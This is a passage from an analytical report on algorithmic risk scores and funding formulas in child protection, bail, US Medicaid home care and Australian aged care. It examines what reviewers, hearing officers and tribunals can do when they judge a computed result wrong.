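The researchers measured harm through statewide hospital records, so their results did not depend on what the agency noticed. Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would appear about 7 times in 100. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children the agency removed during the trial and those it did not.

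The result for the index is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the index's six parts in advance, but not the index itself. The tool had no detectable effect on removals or new reports, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2025 Grimon and Mills reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries. In an earlier draft, they had also found that workers with the tool shifted slightly away from high-scoring children. In the February 2026 version, they trace that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool, and they now leave those children out. The correction is sensible, but the 21 per cent figure is best treated as provisional.

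Teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they had the tool, and they did not investigate more high-scoring children when they could see the scores. If the county had judged the tool by its agreement rate, it would have concluded that the tool had failed.

Part of the evidence that teams chose better with the tool comes from the children they decided not to investigate. These children later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, than the children whom teams without the tool decided not to investigate. The lottery had made the groups with and without the tool alike, and none of these children were investigated, so teams with the tool were probably leaving out safer children. This result is only marginally significant on its own. However, among the children who were investigated, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of cases with the tool, compared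 with 6 per cent without it.

### Why help did not require agreement

Grimon and Mills explain this by distinguishing a child's risk, which the score predicts, from the good that another investigation would do. A girl with a long history may score 20, but another visit may add little if an investigator visited last month. Of the children with the highest score, 30 per cent had an investigation in the previous year. A boy with a middling score may need a visit urgently because a violent relative has just moved in.

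On this account, the tool summarised the old records and gave workers more time to think about what had changed. There is modest support for this in the workers' notes, where teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out the simpler explanation that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

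They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had automatically investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Under realistic assumptions about how much investigations help, workers with the tool did slightly better than the most favourable estimate for this rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone is less certain than it sounds. The automatic rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

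A default of investigating children with the very highest scores, like Allegheny County's, might have added little. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool, but only 0.1 above it with the tool. Once workers could see the score, they seem to have found most of the endangered children in this group without an order to investigate all of them.

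The effect on racial disparities is harder to judge because the trial included only 170 Black children. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. The gap almost disappeared when teams had the tool, but the smallest group in this comparison had only 23 children.

### A second trial with a different pattern

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo tested a risk score on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities widened.

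This finding supports the view that a score can help child protection staff. It does not support the idea that a score must work by turning their attention elsewhere, because in Northampton County the score moved services towards the children with the highest scores. The measure of success, a fall in reports, is also weaker than hospital records. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family people were reporting, so the placements themselves may explain some of the fall.

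### When an override is likely to help

The Wisconsin and Colorado trials mainly measure the effect of showing officials a score, while Angelova and her co-authors measure the effect of letting judges depart from a score they have already seen. A score could therefore improve decisions even if most overrides of it make them worse.

Across these studies, closer agreement with the tool was a poor sign of better decisions. The Dane County judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it but was no more accurate. Judges facing re-election more often followed advice to detain, with little change in misconduct. In Colorado, workers apparently made better decisions without following the score more closely.

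Overrides seem most useful when the official has relevant information that the score lacks and knows what the score already covers. Colorado's workers had the current allegation and knew that the tool did not use it. Grimon and Mills suggest that this division of information may have contributed to the tool's success. Allegheny County, by contrast, added the current allegation to its model in 2018 at the screeners' request. Adding information to a model can make it more accurate but also make it harder for staff to see what they can add. A trial comparing the two designs would be more useful than another comparison of agreement rates.

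Extra information isn't enough, though, because the weaker judges in the bail study also had it and used it badly. This is a reason to limit the grounds for an override, as Michigan does for high-scoring prisoners, instead of banning overrides. A bail rule might let judges depart from the recommendation because a treatment place has become available, but not because of an out-of-state address. None of these studies tested a list of permitted grounds, and a bad list would exclude the evidence that the best judges used.

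The settings also limit how far the results apply. Grimon and Mills point out that the Wisconsin trial covered a single judge, and the workers in their own study decided in teams that had to agree. Neither setting is much like that of a hearing officer who sits alone and hears a challenge to a decision already made.

### Accuracy is not the whole of a good decision

All of these studies evaluate a decision by what happened later. In the Dane County analysis, cash bail counts as correct if the arrestee would otherwise have missed a court date, whether he is accused of shoplifting or armed robbery, and whether he pays the next morning or spends two months in jail because he can't. The researchers can give needless bail more weight overall, but their measure does not account for whether bail was proportionate to the risk. The main outcomes in the Colorado trial count injuries to children but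 not the distress of families investigated needlessly.

These measures also don't count any value in hearing the person affected. The reported results do not separate overrides that followed something a defendant said from those that came from a judge's own hunch. The first kind might succeed more often. If an agency used this research to support the *Mathews* argument that a hearing would add little accuracy, a court would need to know whether they do before deciding whether the hearing was worth its cost. In Colorado, families took no part in the meetings, and those whom the agency did not investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them.

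The requirements of a good experiment can conflict with those of a fair hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that arrestees don't know whether the judge has a PSA report, since knowing might change how they behave after release. But an arrestee who doesn't know about the report can't point out errors in it, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else.

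## United States home care: hearing officers and computed hours

Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes, which states run under federal rules. Unlike families reported to a child abuse hotline, who may never learn that a score existed, people who get help at home through Medicaid learn what the formula produced and have a right to a hearing about it. In Idaho, West Virginia and Washington, however, hearing officers have had to accept computed budgets or hours that agency staff had some power to exceed.

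### From a questionnaire to hours or dollars

Many people who qualify for a nursing home or similar institution can choose Medicaid care at home instead, including help with washing, dressing, eating and using the toilet. An assessor, often a nurse, visits and fills in a questionnaire. Software then converts the answers into hours of help or an annual budget. Arkansas and Washington set hours by sorting people into groups under fixed rules. Idaho and West Virginia relied on statistical models based on the services earlier participants had used.

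*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how Idaho calculates a participant's budget. An assessor fills in a six-page inventory by hand and copies it into a computer form. For toileting, for example, she chooses between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and the software assigns a dollar amount to her answer. Every budget starts from a fixed sum, which for a participant called K.C. was $24,476.75 in 2011–12. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for K.C.'s age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before it accounted for the other answers. K.C. then had to propose a plan of services that cost no more than the final figure.

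### What a fair hearing is meant to decide

Federal Medicaid law requires states to offer a "fair hearing" to people whose services they refuse or reduce. The hearing must meet the standards that *Goldberg* set, and the person may see the case file beforehand. States need not hold one if the only issue is a law that automatically changes benefits for a whole group. The hearing is for deciding how the rules apply to one person, and other bodies set the rules.

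Someone in K.C.'s position could object to a budget in three ways:

- **A wrong answer.** The assessor entered "assistance" for toileting, but K.C. needs "total support".
- **A bad fit.** Every answer is correct, but K.C. needs someone awake beside her at night for a reason that no question covers.
- **An unlawful formula.** The state adopted the formula without public notice, built it from unreliable data or included a reduction that federal law forbids.

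A hearing officer can usually correct a wrong answer in the assessment, and the software then recalculates the hours. She can adjust hours that don't fit the person's needs only if the state's rules contain an exception and let her apply it. She can rarely do anything about an unlawful formula, even if she agrees that it is unlawful.

### Heckler v. Campbell and its limits

The legal starting point is *Heckler v. Campbell*, a 1983 U.S. Supreme Court case about Social Security disability benefits. Carmen Campbell had worked as a hotel maid until a back condition and high blood pressure stopped her. The judge at her agency hearing found that she could still do light work. To decide whether enough suitable jobs existed, he used a table in the agency's published regulations that gives a finding of disabled or not disabled based on physical ability, age, education and work experience. An appeals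 court wanted the agency to identify particular jobs that Campbell could do, but the Supreme Court held that it did not have to.

The justices reasoned that the number of jobs in the national economy for people with given characteristics does not vary from one claimant to the next. The agency could therefore settle that question once, by regulation, instead of calling an expert at every hearing. But the judge still had to assess Campbell's own abilities from the evidence. The table was binding only for people it accurately described, and claimants could show that it did not apply to them.

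A state can argue that a home care formula works the same way, because the average cost of helping people with similar answers is also a general fact. This seems a fair defence of using the formula for a starting figure, but a weaker one for making that figure final, since the time it takes to bathe a particular woman is a fact about her. If the formula is unpublished, *Heckler* may not help the state at all, because the public has had no chance to comment on the formula and the person at the hearing cannot show that it fits her badly without knowing what it assumes.

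### Arkansas: from the nurse to the algorithm

Until 2013, nurses from the Arkansas Department of Human Services asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help each person should get, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout named after the state's home care programme. The nurses then began using a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but still set the hours. From January 2016 they asked the same questions, but an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups placed each person in one of 23 groups and set the hours.

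Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that the new system reduced her care from 46 hours a week to 35 and cut hours for 47 per cent of participants. Federal Judge Marshall ruled that the department had not adequately explained the changes to her.

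Hearing officers could still correct the assessment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Decision to cut care for man, 79, reversed* describes the successful appeal of a dialysis patient named King. A witness named Hendrix had originally awarded him 94 hours a month, up from 52. Hendrix testified that the results could vary with King's condition, and that King might seem to need more help when dialysis had weakened him. King said he could move around far less than a year earlier. This testimony concerned whether the assessment answers described him correctly, a kind of dispute that a hearing can resolve.

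An appeal that accepted the answers and argued that the hours were too few would have been harder to win. Federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool* quotes an email in which a federal Medicaid official told the state that it could not go back to letting nurses allocate hours at their discretion. A hearing officer who set the hours on her own judgement would presumably have faced the same objection.

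Seven participants challenged the formula itself in state court in January 2017, saying it had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, decided later that year, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. It also held that the plaintiffs did not have to go through agency hearings first. That was sensible, because seven hearings about individual needs could not have settled whether the department had adopted the system lawfully.

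On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted the necessary rules, because it had not given the public adequate notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule and that a legislative committee approved it the same week. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court overturned a contempt order against the department that arose from the dispute. In a dissent quoted in the newspaper's *Justices overturn contempt-of-court order*, Chief Justice Kemp wrote that the department had offered no evidence to justify an emergency rule and appeared to have circumvented Griffen's order.

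In *Ledgerwood*, a single ruling against the formula could stop the department from using it on anyone, which no hearing officer could have done. But Griffen ruled on how the department had adopted the formula, so the department could respond with a new rule, whether or not 35 hours a week was enough for Jacobs.

The department later introduced a different assessment system, and recipients sued again. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes their claim that the new notices also failed to explain reductions. Under a 2023 settlement, anyone who appeals a cut in time keeps their existing care until the decision unless they opt out, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). Most Medicaid programmes continue care during an appeal only if the person requests it. The change protects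 people who would not make that request, but it does not give the hearing officer more power over the hours.

### Idaho: an appeal without the scoring sheets

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities took part in Idaho's programme. When the state reduced some of their budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget neither triggered the right to a fair hearing nor deprived anyone of property, because participants could appeal later if the state rejected their service plan. But by then the budget already limited what the plan could contain. The federal appeals court upheld an order against the reductions and required notices detailed enough for participants to prepare a response.

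Judge Winmill then examined the tool and the appeal process in his March 2016 decision. The department had started with 3,512 participant records, but its software could use only 733, about a fifth. Staff had discarded many as plainly wrong or incomplete, including one that gave a budget of $24 million. The department's analyst argued that the remaining sample was large enough. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested undiscovered ones. The analyst himself had noticed that one region was substantially underrepresented. The department knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. After the lawsuit began, it stopped, on legal advice, testing and improving the tool.

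The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave between 10 and 15 per cent of participants too small a budget. The department pointed out that the average participant used less than the full budget, but Winmill rightly considered this no answer for the hundreds who needed more. He also noted that staff had increased 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, before the department abolished that process. This is weaker evidence of how often the tool was wrong, because people with the clearest complaints were probably the most likely to seek a review, but it does suggest that the reviews corrected real problems.

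Participants instead had an informal review by one of two programme managers. The manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. That phrase came from a 2011 statute, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined it. One manager testified that she relied on her own judgement. Participants who lost the review did not learn the reason.

A hearing officer could then uphold the department's decision on the service plan or send it back for reconsideration. She could not change the budget or approve a service the department had rejected.

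Participants could not properly prove even that an answer was wrong. Part of the score came from a commercial booklet of about 20 pages. The assessor copied numbers from it by hand onto three worksheets and then added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers in the booklet but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to make the department produce it at hearings. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn what to answer. Winmill held that the ban violated due process, because the *Mathews* factors favoured the participants and a confidentiality order could protect the publisher.

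He also considered who would conduct the appeal. The manager said the department expected participants to rely on guardians and planning teams, but almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian or conservator. A service coordinator testified that preparing a case took many hours and that most of her clients could not read the notice. The state did not specifically pay anyone for this work. Participants without help could benefit very little from the right to a hearing, however much power the hearing officer had.

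Winmill gave the department 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them at a hearing;
- to get a commitment from a suitable person to help each participant before the informal review;
- to define "health and safety" and the evidence needed to prove it;
- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

Winmill also rejected the department's third attempt at a notice, because an assessor could tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without explaining how. None of the four plans would let a hearing officer set a budget, but he seems to have expected better evidence, clearer standards and a better tool to be enough. These changes would make wrong answers much easier to correct, but if the formula fitted someone badly, that person would still depend on the department.

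The judge also did not order Idaho to pay for every service that participants needed. He refused to rule that every cut made for budget reasons would put participants at serious risk of having to enter an institution, because their disabilities differed too much and the court would have to examine each person's situation.

### West Virginia: a budget that nobody could explain

A private contractor, APS Healthcare, calculated budgets for West Virginia's programme with a formula that it kept secret. In *Michael T. v. Bowling* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 2016), the state official responsible for the programme testified that she did not know specifically which factors the formula used. Participants' budget letters gave only the amount.

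The secrecy did less damage while APS also handled requests for more money, because it routinely approved them. In September 2014 the state found that the programme was overspending and took over those approvals. The number of people allowed to exceed their budgets fell from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015. The plaintiffs lost services although their needs had not diminished. Their computed budgets had been defaults that APS often overrode, but became close to binding once the state handled the exceptions.

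The state said that it would still exceed a budget if someone's health and safety required it. But its letters refusing several plaintiffs' requests gave only one reason, that the request exceeded the budget. When two of them appealed, the hearing officers held that the budget could rise only if their assessed needs had changed, which left no remedy for someone whose budget had been too low from the start. In another case, the officer dismissed an appeal because the budget limit was a matter "of policy, which the Board of Review has no authority to change". The board holds West Virginia's fair hearings.

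The agency won every fair hearing in the 2015–16 fiscal year. The decisions before the court suggest that this was because hearing officers upheld the refusal whenever the person's needs had not changed, rather than because the agency had decided every case well. At one hearing, the state's lawyer argued that the board could not examine how the budget was set.

Judge Johnston found that the plaintiffs were likely to win because the formula had no "ascertainable standards". Nobody could tell what it counted or how much weight each factor carried, so participants could not challenge the result meaningfully. He did not find that their budgets were wrong. As a temporary measure, he ordered the state to restore the named plaintiffs' 2014 budgets where it had since reduced them.

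The judge soon allowed the case to proceed on behalf of everyone subject to the formula, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. But he declined for the time being to extend the restored budgets to the whole group (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, *T. et al v. Bowling et al*, 2017). He later arranged for the named plaintiffs' protection to expire in stages as the state replaced the formula with a new system (same court, *T. et al v. Bowling et al*, 2018).

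### Washington: a public rule that binds the judge

Washington's formula, called CARE, is in the state's published regulations, so its problems had nothing to do with secrecy. An assessor scores the person's abilities and mental condition, and the scores place the person in a group with a set number of hours per month. The department then deducts hours for help the person already gets from relatives or friends.

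One deduction applied to everyone who lived with their paid carer. The department reasoned that carers cook, clean and shop for themselves anyway, so it automatically treated the recipient's need for help with these tasks as met and cut the hours by 15 per cent. David Jenkins, who had HIV/AIDS and liver failure and whose partner looked after him, went from 185 hours a month to 153. Another recipient, Tommye Myers, needed a special diet. The son who cared for her estimated that he spent 45 hours a month preparing her meals, on top of cooking for the rest of the household.

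Jenkins, Myers and a third recipient lost at their agency hearings. Their domestic arrangements were irrelevant because no evidence could overcome the rule's assumption that they needed less paid help. The Washington State Department of Social and Health Services' *WAC 388-02-0220* requires administrative law judges to apply the department's rules first and to turn to other law, including federal statutes, only if no department rule covers the issue. Under *WAC 388-02-0225* (2000), only a court may find a department rule invalid. The judge may at most let the parties argue at the hearing that a rule is invalid, so that a court can consider the argument later.

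The trial courts struck down the deduction, and the Washington Supreme Court agreed in *Jenkins v. Department of Social & Health Services* (2007). Federal law requires a state to give comparable help to Medicaid recipients with comparable needs. Once the department had assessed how many hours someone needed, it could not reduce that number without showing that this person needed fewer. A department study had found that live-in carers spent 33 to 42 per cent of their time on household tasks, but nobody could explain how the department got from those figures to a 15 per cent deduction. The court still allowed the department to use CARE to sort people into groups.

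The department had cited *Weinberger v. Salfi*, a 1975 U.S. Supreme Court decision, to argue that agencies may use broad rules to avoid the difficulty of examining each case. The Washington court replied that *Salfi* concerned people trying to qualify for benefits, whereas Jenkins already qualified. It added that the department had itself chosen to assess people individually. The second point is stronger, because the expense of individual assessment is a poor reason to ignore the results once the department has paid for it.

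After *Jenkins*, the department kept a similar rule for children, which it had adopted in 2005. The rule treated certain needs as met because of a child's age and made further deductions if the child lived with a parent. Samantha A., who had Down's syndrome and many other difficulties, qualified for round-the-clock care in an institution but lived with her mother. CARE computed 90 hours of help a month for her, and the children's rule automatically reduced that to 39. Her medical provider recommended 96 hours.

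In the Washington Supreme Court's *Samantha A. v. Department of Social & Health Services* (2011), the department argued that every parent has to bathe a four-year-old, so Medicaid should not pay for it. The court answered that the rule made no allowance for a disabled child who may need much more help with bathing, or several baths a day. It struck the rule down for the same reason as in *Jenkins*. Department staff could have made an exception for Samantha but refused, and the regulations gave her no right to a hearing on the refusal.

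The Washington State Department of Social and Health Services' *WSR 14-04-097* (2014) replaced the irrebuttable assumptions about age and informal support. The new rule took effect in March 2014, almost seven years after *Jenkins*.

### A new hearing with the same result

A de novo hearing can achieve little when the judge must apply the same formula, as Samantha's figures show. Suppose an administrative law judge had heard her case afresh under the old rule, listened to her mother, accepted all the medical evidence, and found every answer in the assessment correct. The formula would still have produced 90 hours, the children's rule would still have reduced them to 39, and the judge would have had to order 39.

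She could have helped if the assessor had made a mistake that put Samantha in the wrong group. De novo review lets a judge decide all the facts afresh, but this matters only if different facts can change the result. The table compares the levels of appeal in the three states at the time of the cases.

| Level | Idaho | West Virginia | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Could raise a budget for health and safety | Could exceed a budget for health and safety | Could grant an exception, with no hearing if they refused |
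| Hearing officer | Could uphold a decision or return it, but not change the budget | Could uphold or reverse, but treated the budget limit as policy | Could decide the facts afresh, but had to apply the department's rules |
| Further review in the agency | The department's director or a delegate | None before court | A review judge bound by the same rules |
| Court | A federal judge could decide whether the process was constitutional | A federal judge could decide the same question | State judges could strike down a rule and interpret federal law without deferring to the department |

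Washington's review judge had no more authority over an unlawful rule than the judge at the first hearing, so appealing within the department could not have saved Samantha's hours. Washington's courts can invalidate a rule, but only if it is unconstitutional, exceeds the agency's legal authority, was adopted without the required procedure, or is arbitrary and capricious. They may therefore have to uphold a rule that is wrong for one person.

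The agency's position has some merit, because if every hearing officer could disregard a regulation, two people with identical needs might get different hours depending on who heard their cases, and the state would lose control of its spending. But a state could avoid most of these problems by letting hearing officers grant the exceptions its own staff can already grant. The officers would apply the same written test as the staff, such as Idaho's "health and safety" standard once the department had defined it, and the agency could appeal if they applied it too generously.

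### Challenging the formula since 2025

Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) point out in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* that even a successful appeal leaves the formula unchanged. The next person with the same problem has to file a separate appeal, and many free legal services organisations are not allowed to bring class actions. For a report by Upturn, a research and advocacy group, Osman, Paul and Weil requested records from all 50 states but obtained the formulas of only five. These formulas determine who qualifies for home care, not how many hours they get. They produced significantly different results for the same person, although all five states applied the same federal requirement.

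The five formulas cannot all measure that requirement correctly, which weakens any claim that their results are objective. Osman and colleagues go further and argue that "fairer" automation is the wrong goal, because the formulas serve to limit spending and draw attention away from the political choice of who deserves care. Their example from Missouri suggests that fixing a formula can still help a good deal. The state published a draft formula in 2018, and an outside audit projected that it would end services for more than half of the people receiving them. After advocates negotiated with the state, the final version removed far fewer people, and those who kept their care did not need a hearing.

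Suing in federal court may have become harder. In June 2025, in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that patients cannot use the main federal civil rights statute to enforce the Medicaid Act's guarantee of free choice of provider. States will probably cite that ruling against lawsuits based on other parts of the act, including the right to a fair hearing. The ruling should matter less for constitutional due process claims, like those that succeeded in Idaho and West Virginia, or for claims brought in state court under state administrative law, like Washington's.

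A successful lawsuit can also take years to change the system. Idaho agreed in a 2016 settlement to develop a new system with advice from participants and their families. The ACLU of Idaho, which helped bring the case, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state has yet to put a fair one into practice. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who works with both sides, to speed up the process.

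## Australian aged care: assessors who cannot change the result

In Idaho, West Virginia and Washington, agency staff had some power to exceed a computed budget even when hearing officers did not. Australia has taken that power from staff as well. Since 1 November 2025, assessors who interview older people about ongoing help at home have had to accept the funding level an algorithm assigns, even if they think it is clinically wrong. Earlier official guidance had said assessors would be able to override it.

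### From an interview to one of eight levels

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays towards services such as cleaning, meals and gardening, so that older people can stay out of residential care. Assessors work for organisations under contract to the government. They visit or phone applicants, ask about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enter the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). They can also use up to 11 clinical scales in the tool, including ones for incontinence, depression and cognition.

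Two algorithms then process the answers. One determines whether the person qualifies for ongoing help and assigns a funding classification, which for Support at Home is a level from 1 to 8. The other assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the funding. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to make the decision, then issues it.

Annual funding ranges from 10,731 Australian dollars at level 1 to 78,106 at level 8, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a Hindustan Times article critical of the tool. Moving one level up or down changes the amount by about $5,300 to $20,000, with an average of $9,625 over the seven steps.

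Documents released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing under freedom of information law describe how the first algorithm works. It assesses three things in turn: what the person can do, how well other help already meets her needs, and "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of others with similar results on the first two.

Joan, an invented applicant, is 84. She has early dementia and can't bathe or cook alone, and her daughter cooks for her. The algorithm assigns her level 3, but her assessor, a nurse, believes she needs level 4 for a reason that none of the assessment answers captures. The nurse can correct any wrong answers, which may change the level, but if there are none, Joan stays at level 3.

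The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the algorithm "rules-based". The term fits the first two layers, which the government's published rules set out, but the third layer is a statistical model that uses regression equations.

### A trial that assumed a human would decide

In 2021 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended a single assessment process for aged care. The department tested the new questionnaire for three months from April 2023, collecting 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultants Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on.

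Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding. They thought it prudent to run any such system this way for a period before full use. Their opinion also depended on the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision. They wrote that their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. They urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

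The trial data had gaps. Assessors used each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those scales. But assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The missing cognition data matters for someone like Joan because critics say the algorithm may underestimate cognitive needs.

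The Hindustan Times article argues that a funding tool should start from the care people turn out to need, then check whether that care produces good results. It found no public evidence that the department had done this. Experts instead used the assessment answers to estimate how much support someone would need, which leaves room for disagreement.

According to the article, each of the 11 scales has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. Whether they compound depends on the formula, because independent errors can partly cancel out when a formula adds scores together. But a small error can still push someone across the boundary between two levels, which costs at least $5,300 a year.

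### How assessors lost the override

The released documents show officials settling the override question in the last weeks before the system began. On 14 October 2025 a senior official circulated agreed "dot points on override", which stated that delegates must classify people according to criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Five days later, in comments on a list of example scenarios, another official warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", presumably meaning that delegates had no legal power to do what the instructions described. The department blacked out most of the exchange, partly to protect legal advice.

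On 31 October, the day before the start, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual. Assessors could now override the tool's outcome only to recommend:

- short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or care after a hospital stay;
- residential care, if they were not also recommending ongoing support at home.

The accompanying message told them not to use the override function to change an ongoing level, for example from 3 to 4.

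Managers planned to telephone every assessment organisation that day. If anyone complained that the department was taking away clinical judgement, they would reply that assessors use their judgement when they complete the assessment and choose the scales, and that the algorithm draws on more than 22,000 earlier assessments. This fairly describes where judgement remains, but it does not help an assessor who has used her judgement throughout and still thinks the result is wrong.

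Officials also prepared an answer in case they were asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was that assessors could not, but should consider culturally appropriate scales. One such scale, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was among the tests that assessors hardly used in the first half of the trial.

The software still has an override button. An assessor who presses it has to enter a reason, and the department said it would monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts, with a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Green worried about agencies that ask for extra paperwork from staff who disagree with an algorithm. In Australia, an assessment organisation whose staff disagree too often may also have to explain itself to the department, which pays it.

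*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao's article for an aged care directory, reports admissions at a Senate hearing that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout and had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The lack of a trial seems to conflict with the department's references to 22,000 trial assessments, but both can be true because the 2023 trial collected answers for building an algorithm. It could not show how well the finished version worked when its result was final.

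### The law behind the binding level

The department's case for removing the override is mainly legal. Delegates approve people for funded services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024. They decide the classification level under section 78, and must follow the rules in doing so. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level. The department reads these criteria as prescriptive. On that reading, the score is as binding as Louisiana's parole threshold, and a delegate has no power to approve any ongoing level except the one the algorithm produces.

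If that reading is right, the manual only restated what the law already required, which explains why assessors could not override the algorithm on 1 November. But it does not justify designing the law that way, because the government wrote the rules and could have included an exception for cases in which the result was clinically wrong.

The reading also has a weak point. On 19 October an official wrote that the rules "spell out the first two layers" but do not specify the regression equations in the third. If so, nobody could work out Joan's level from section 81-10 alone, and the binding result depends partly on formulas outside the rules. Unless the rules give those formulas legal force in some other way, a lawyer could argue that the criteria allow more human discretion than the department thinks.

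The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later said that the department had failed to understand "key components" of its own legal framework and might still not understand them (*Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Orange City Life).

### What 989 requests for review produced

An applicant or her registered supporter has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider a classification. A delegate who finds an error in an assessment has 42 days from the decision to request a correction.

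According to Liao, the department received 989 requests for review in the seven or so months from November 2025 to early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly rate therefore rose roughly tenfold. Even so, if assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

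| Outcome | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The four published outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests without a stated result. Another 383 were still waiting.

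In the 224 cases where the department either affirmed or changed the decision, it changed 59 per cent. That rate is high, but as with Idaho's reviewed budgets, the people who request a review are probably those with the clearest grievances. The rate also does not show that the algorithm was at fault, because a reviewer who must apply the same criteria can still change a level if the assessor recorded something incorrectly.

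More people withdrew their requests than succeeded. Some may have received a new assessment or an explanation that satisfied them, and others may have given up. The 102 requests without standing may include some from relatives who had not registered as supporters. If so, the department turned those requests away because of who signed the form, regardless of their merits.

Applicants also had little basis for challenging a result. The Hindustan Times article notes that they often did not know the reasoning behind the scores that led to their level, and it describes the appeal process as cumbersome and stressful. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with aged care problems, reported a 50 per cent rise in requests for information and advocacy over three months.

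### What a reviewer or a tribunal can change

An internal reviewer can correct a factual error, such as a record that Joan bathes without help, and the algorithm will then produce a new result. But if Joan accepts every answer and argues only that level 3 is too low, then on the department's reading of the law the reviewer cannot change the level any more than the assessor could.

Someone who loses the internal review can usually go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that reviews federal decisions. The tribunal normally makes a fresh decision with the powers of the original official, and it can affirm, vary or set aside the earlier one. Joan could bring evidence from her doctor and her daughter, and the tribunal could make its own findings about what she can do. But it would have to apply section 81-10 to those findings, so it could find every fact in her favour and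 still reach the same result, as happened in a new hearing under Washington's home care formula.

The tribunal is still more useful to Joan than an internal review in one respect, because it does not have to accept the department's manual or legal guidance. It could interpret the Act and the rules for itself, and might conclude that the criteria allow a different level. A court could go further and rule conclusively on whether the criteria are valid, but that would not decide how much care she needs.

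The tribunal would also have trouble checking the calculation. Until October 2026, the department had not published an explanation of how the software turned answers into a level, so a tribunal member who corrected one answer would have needed the department to rerun it.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

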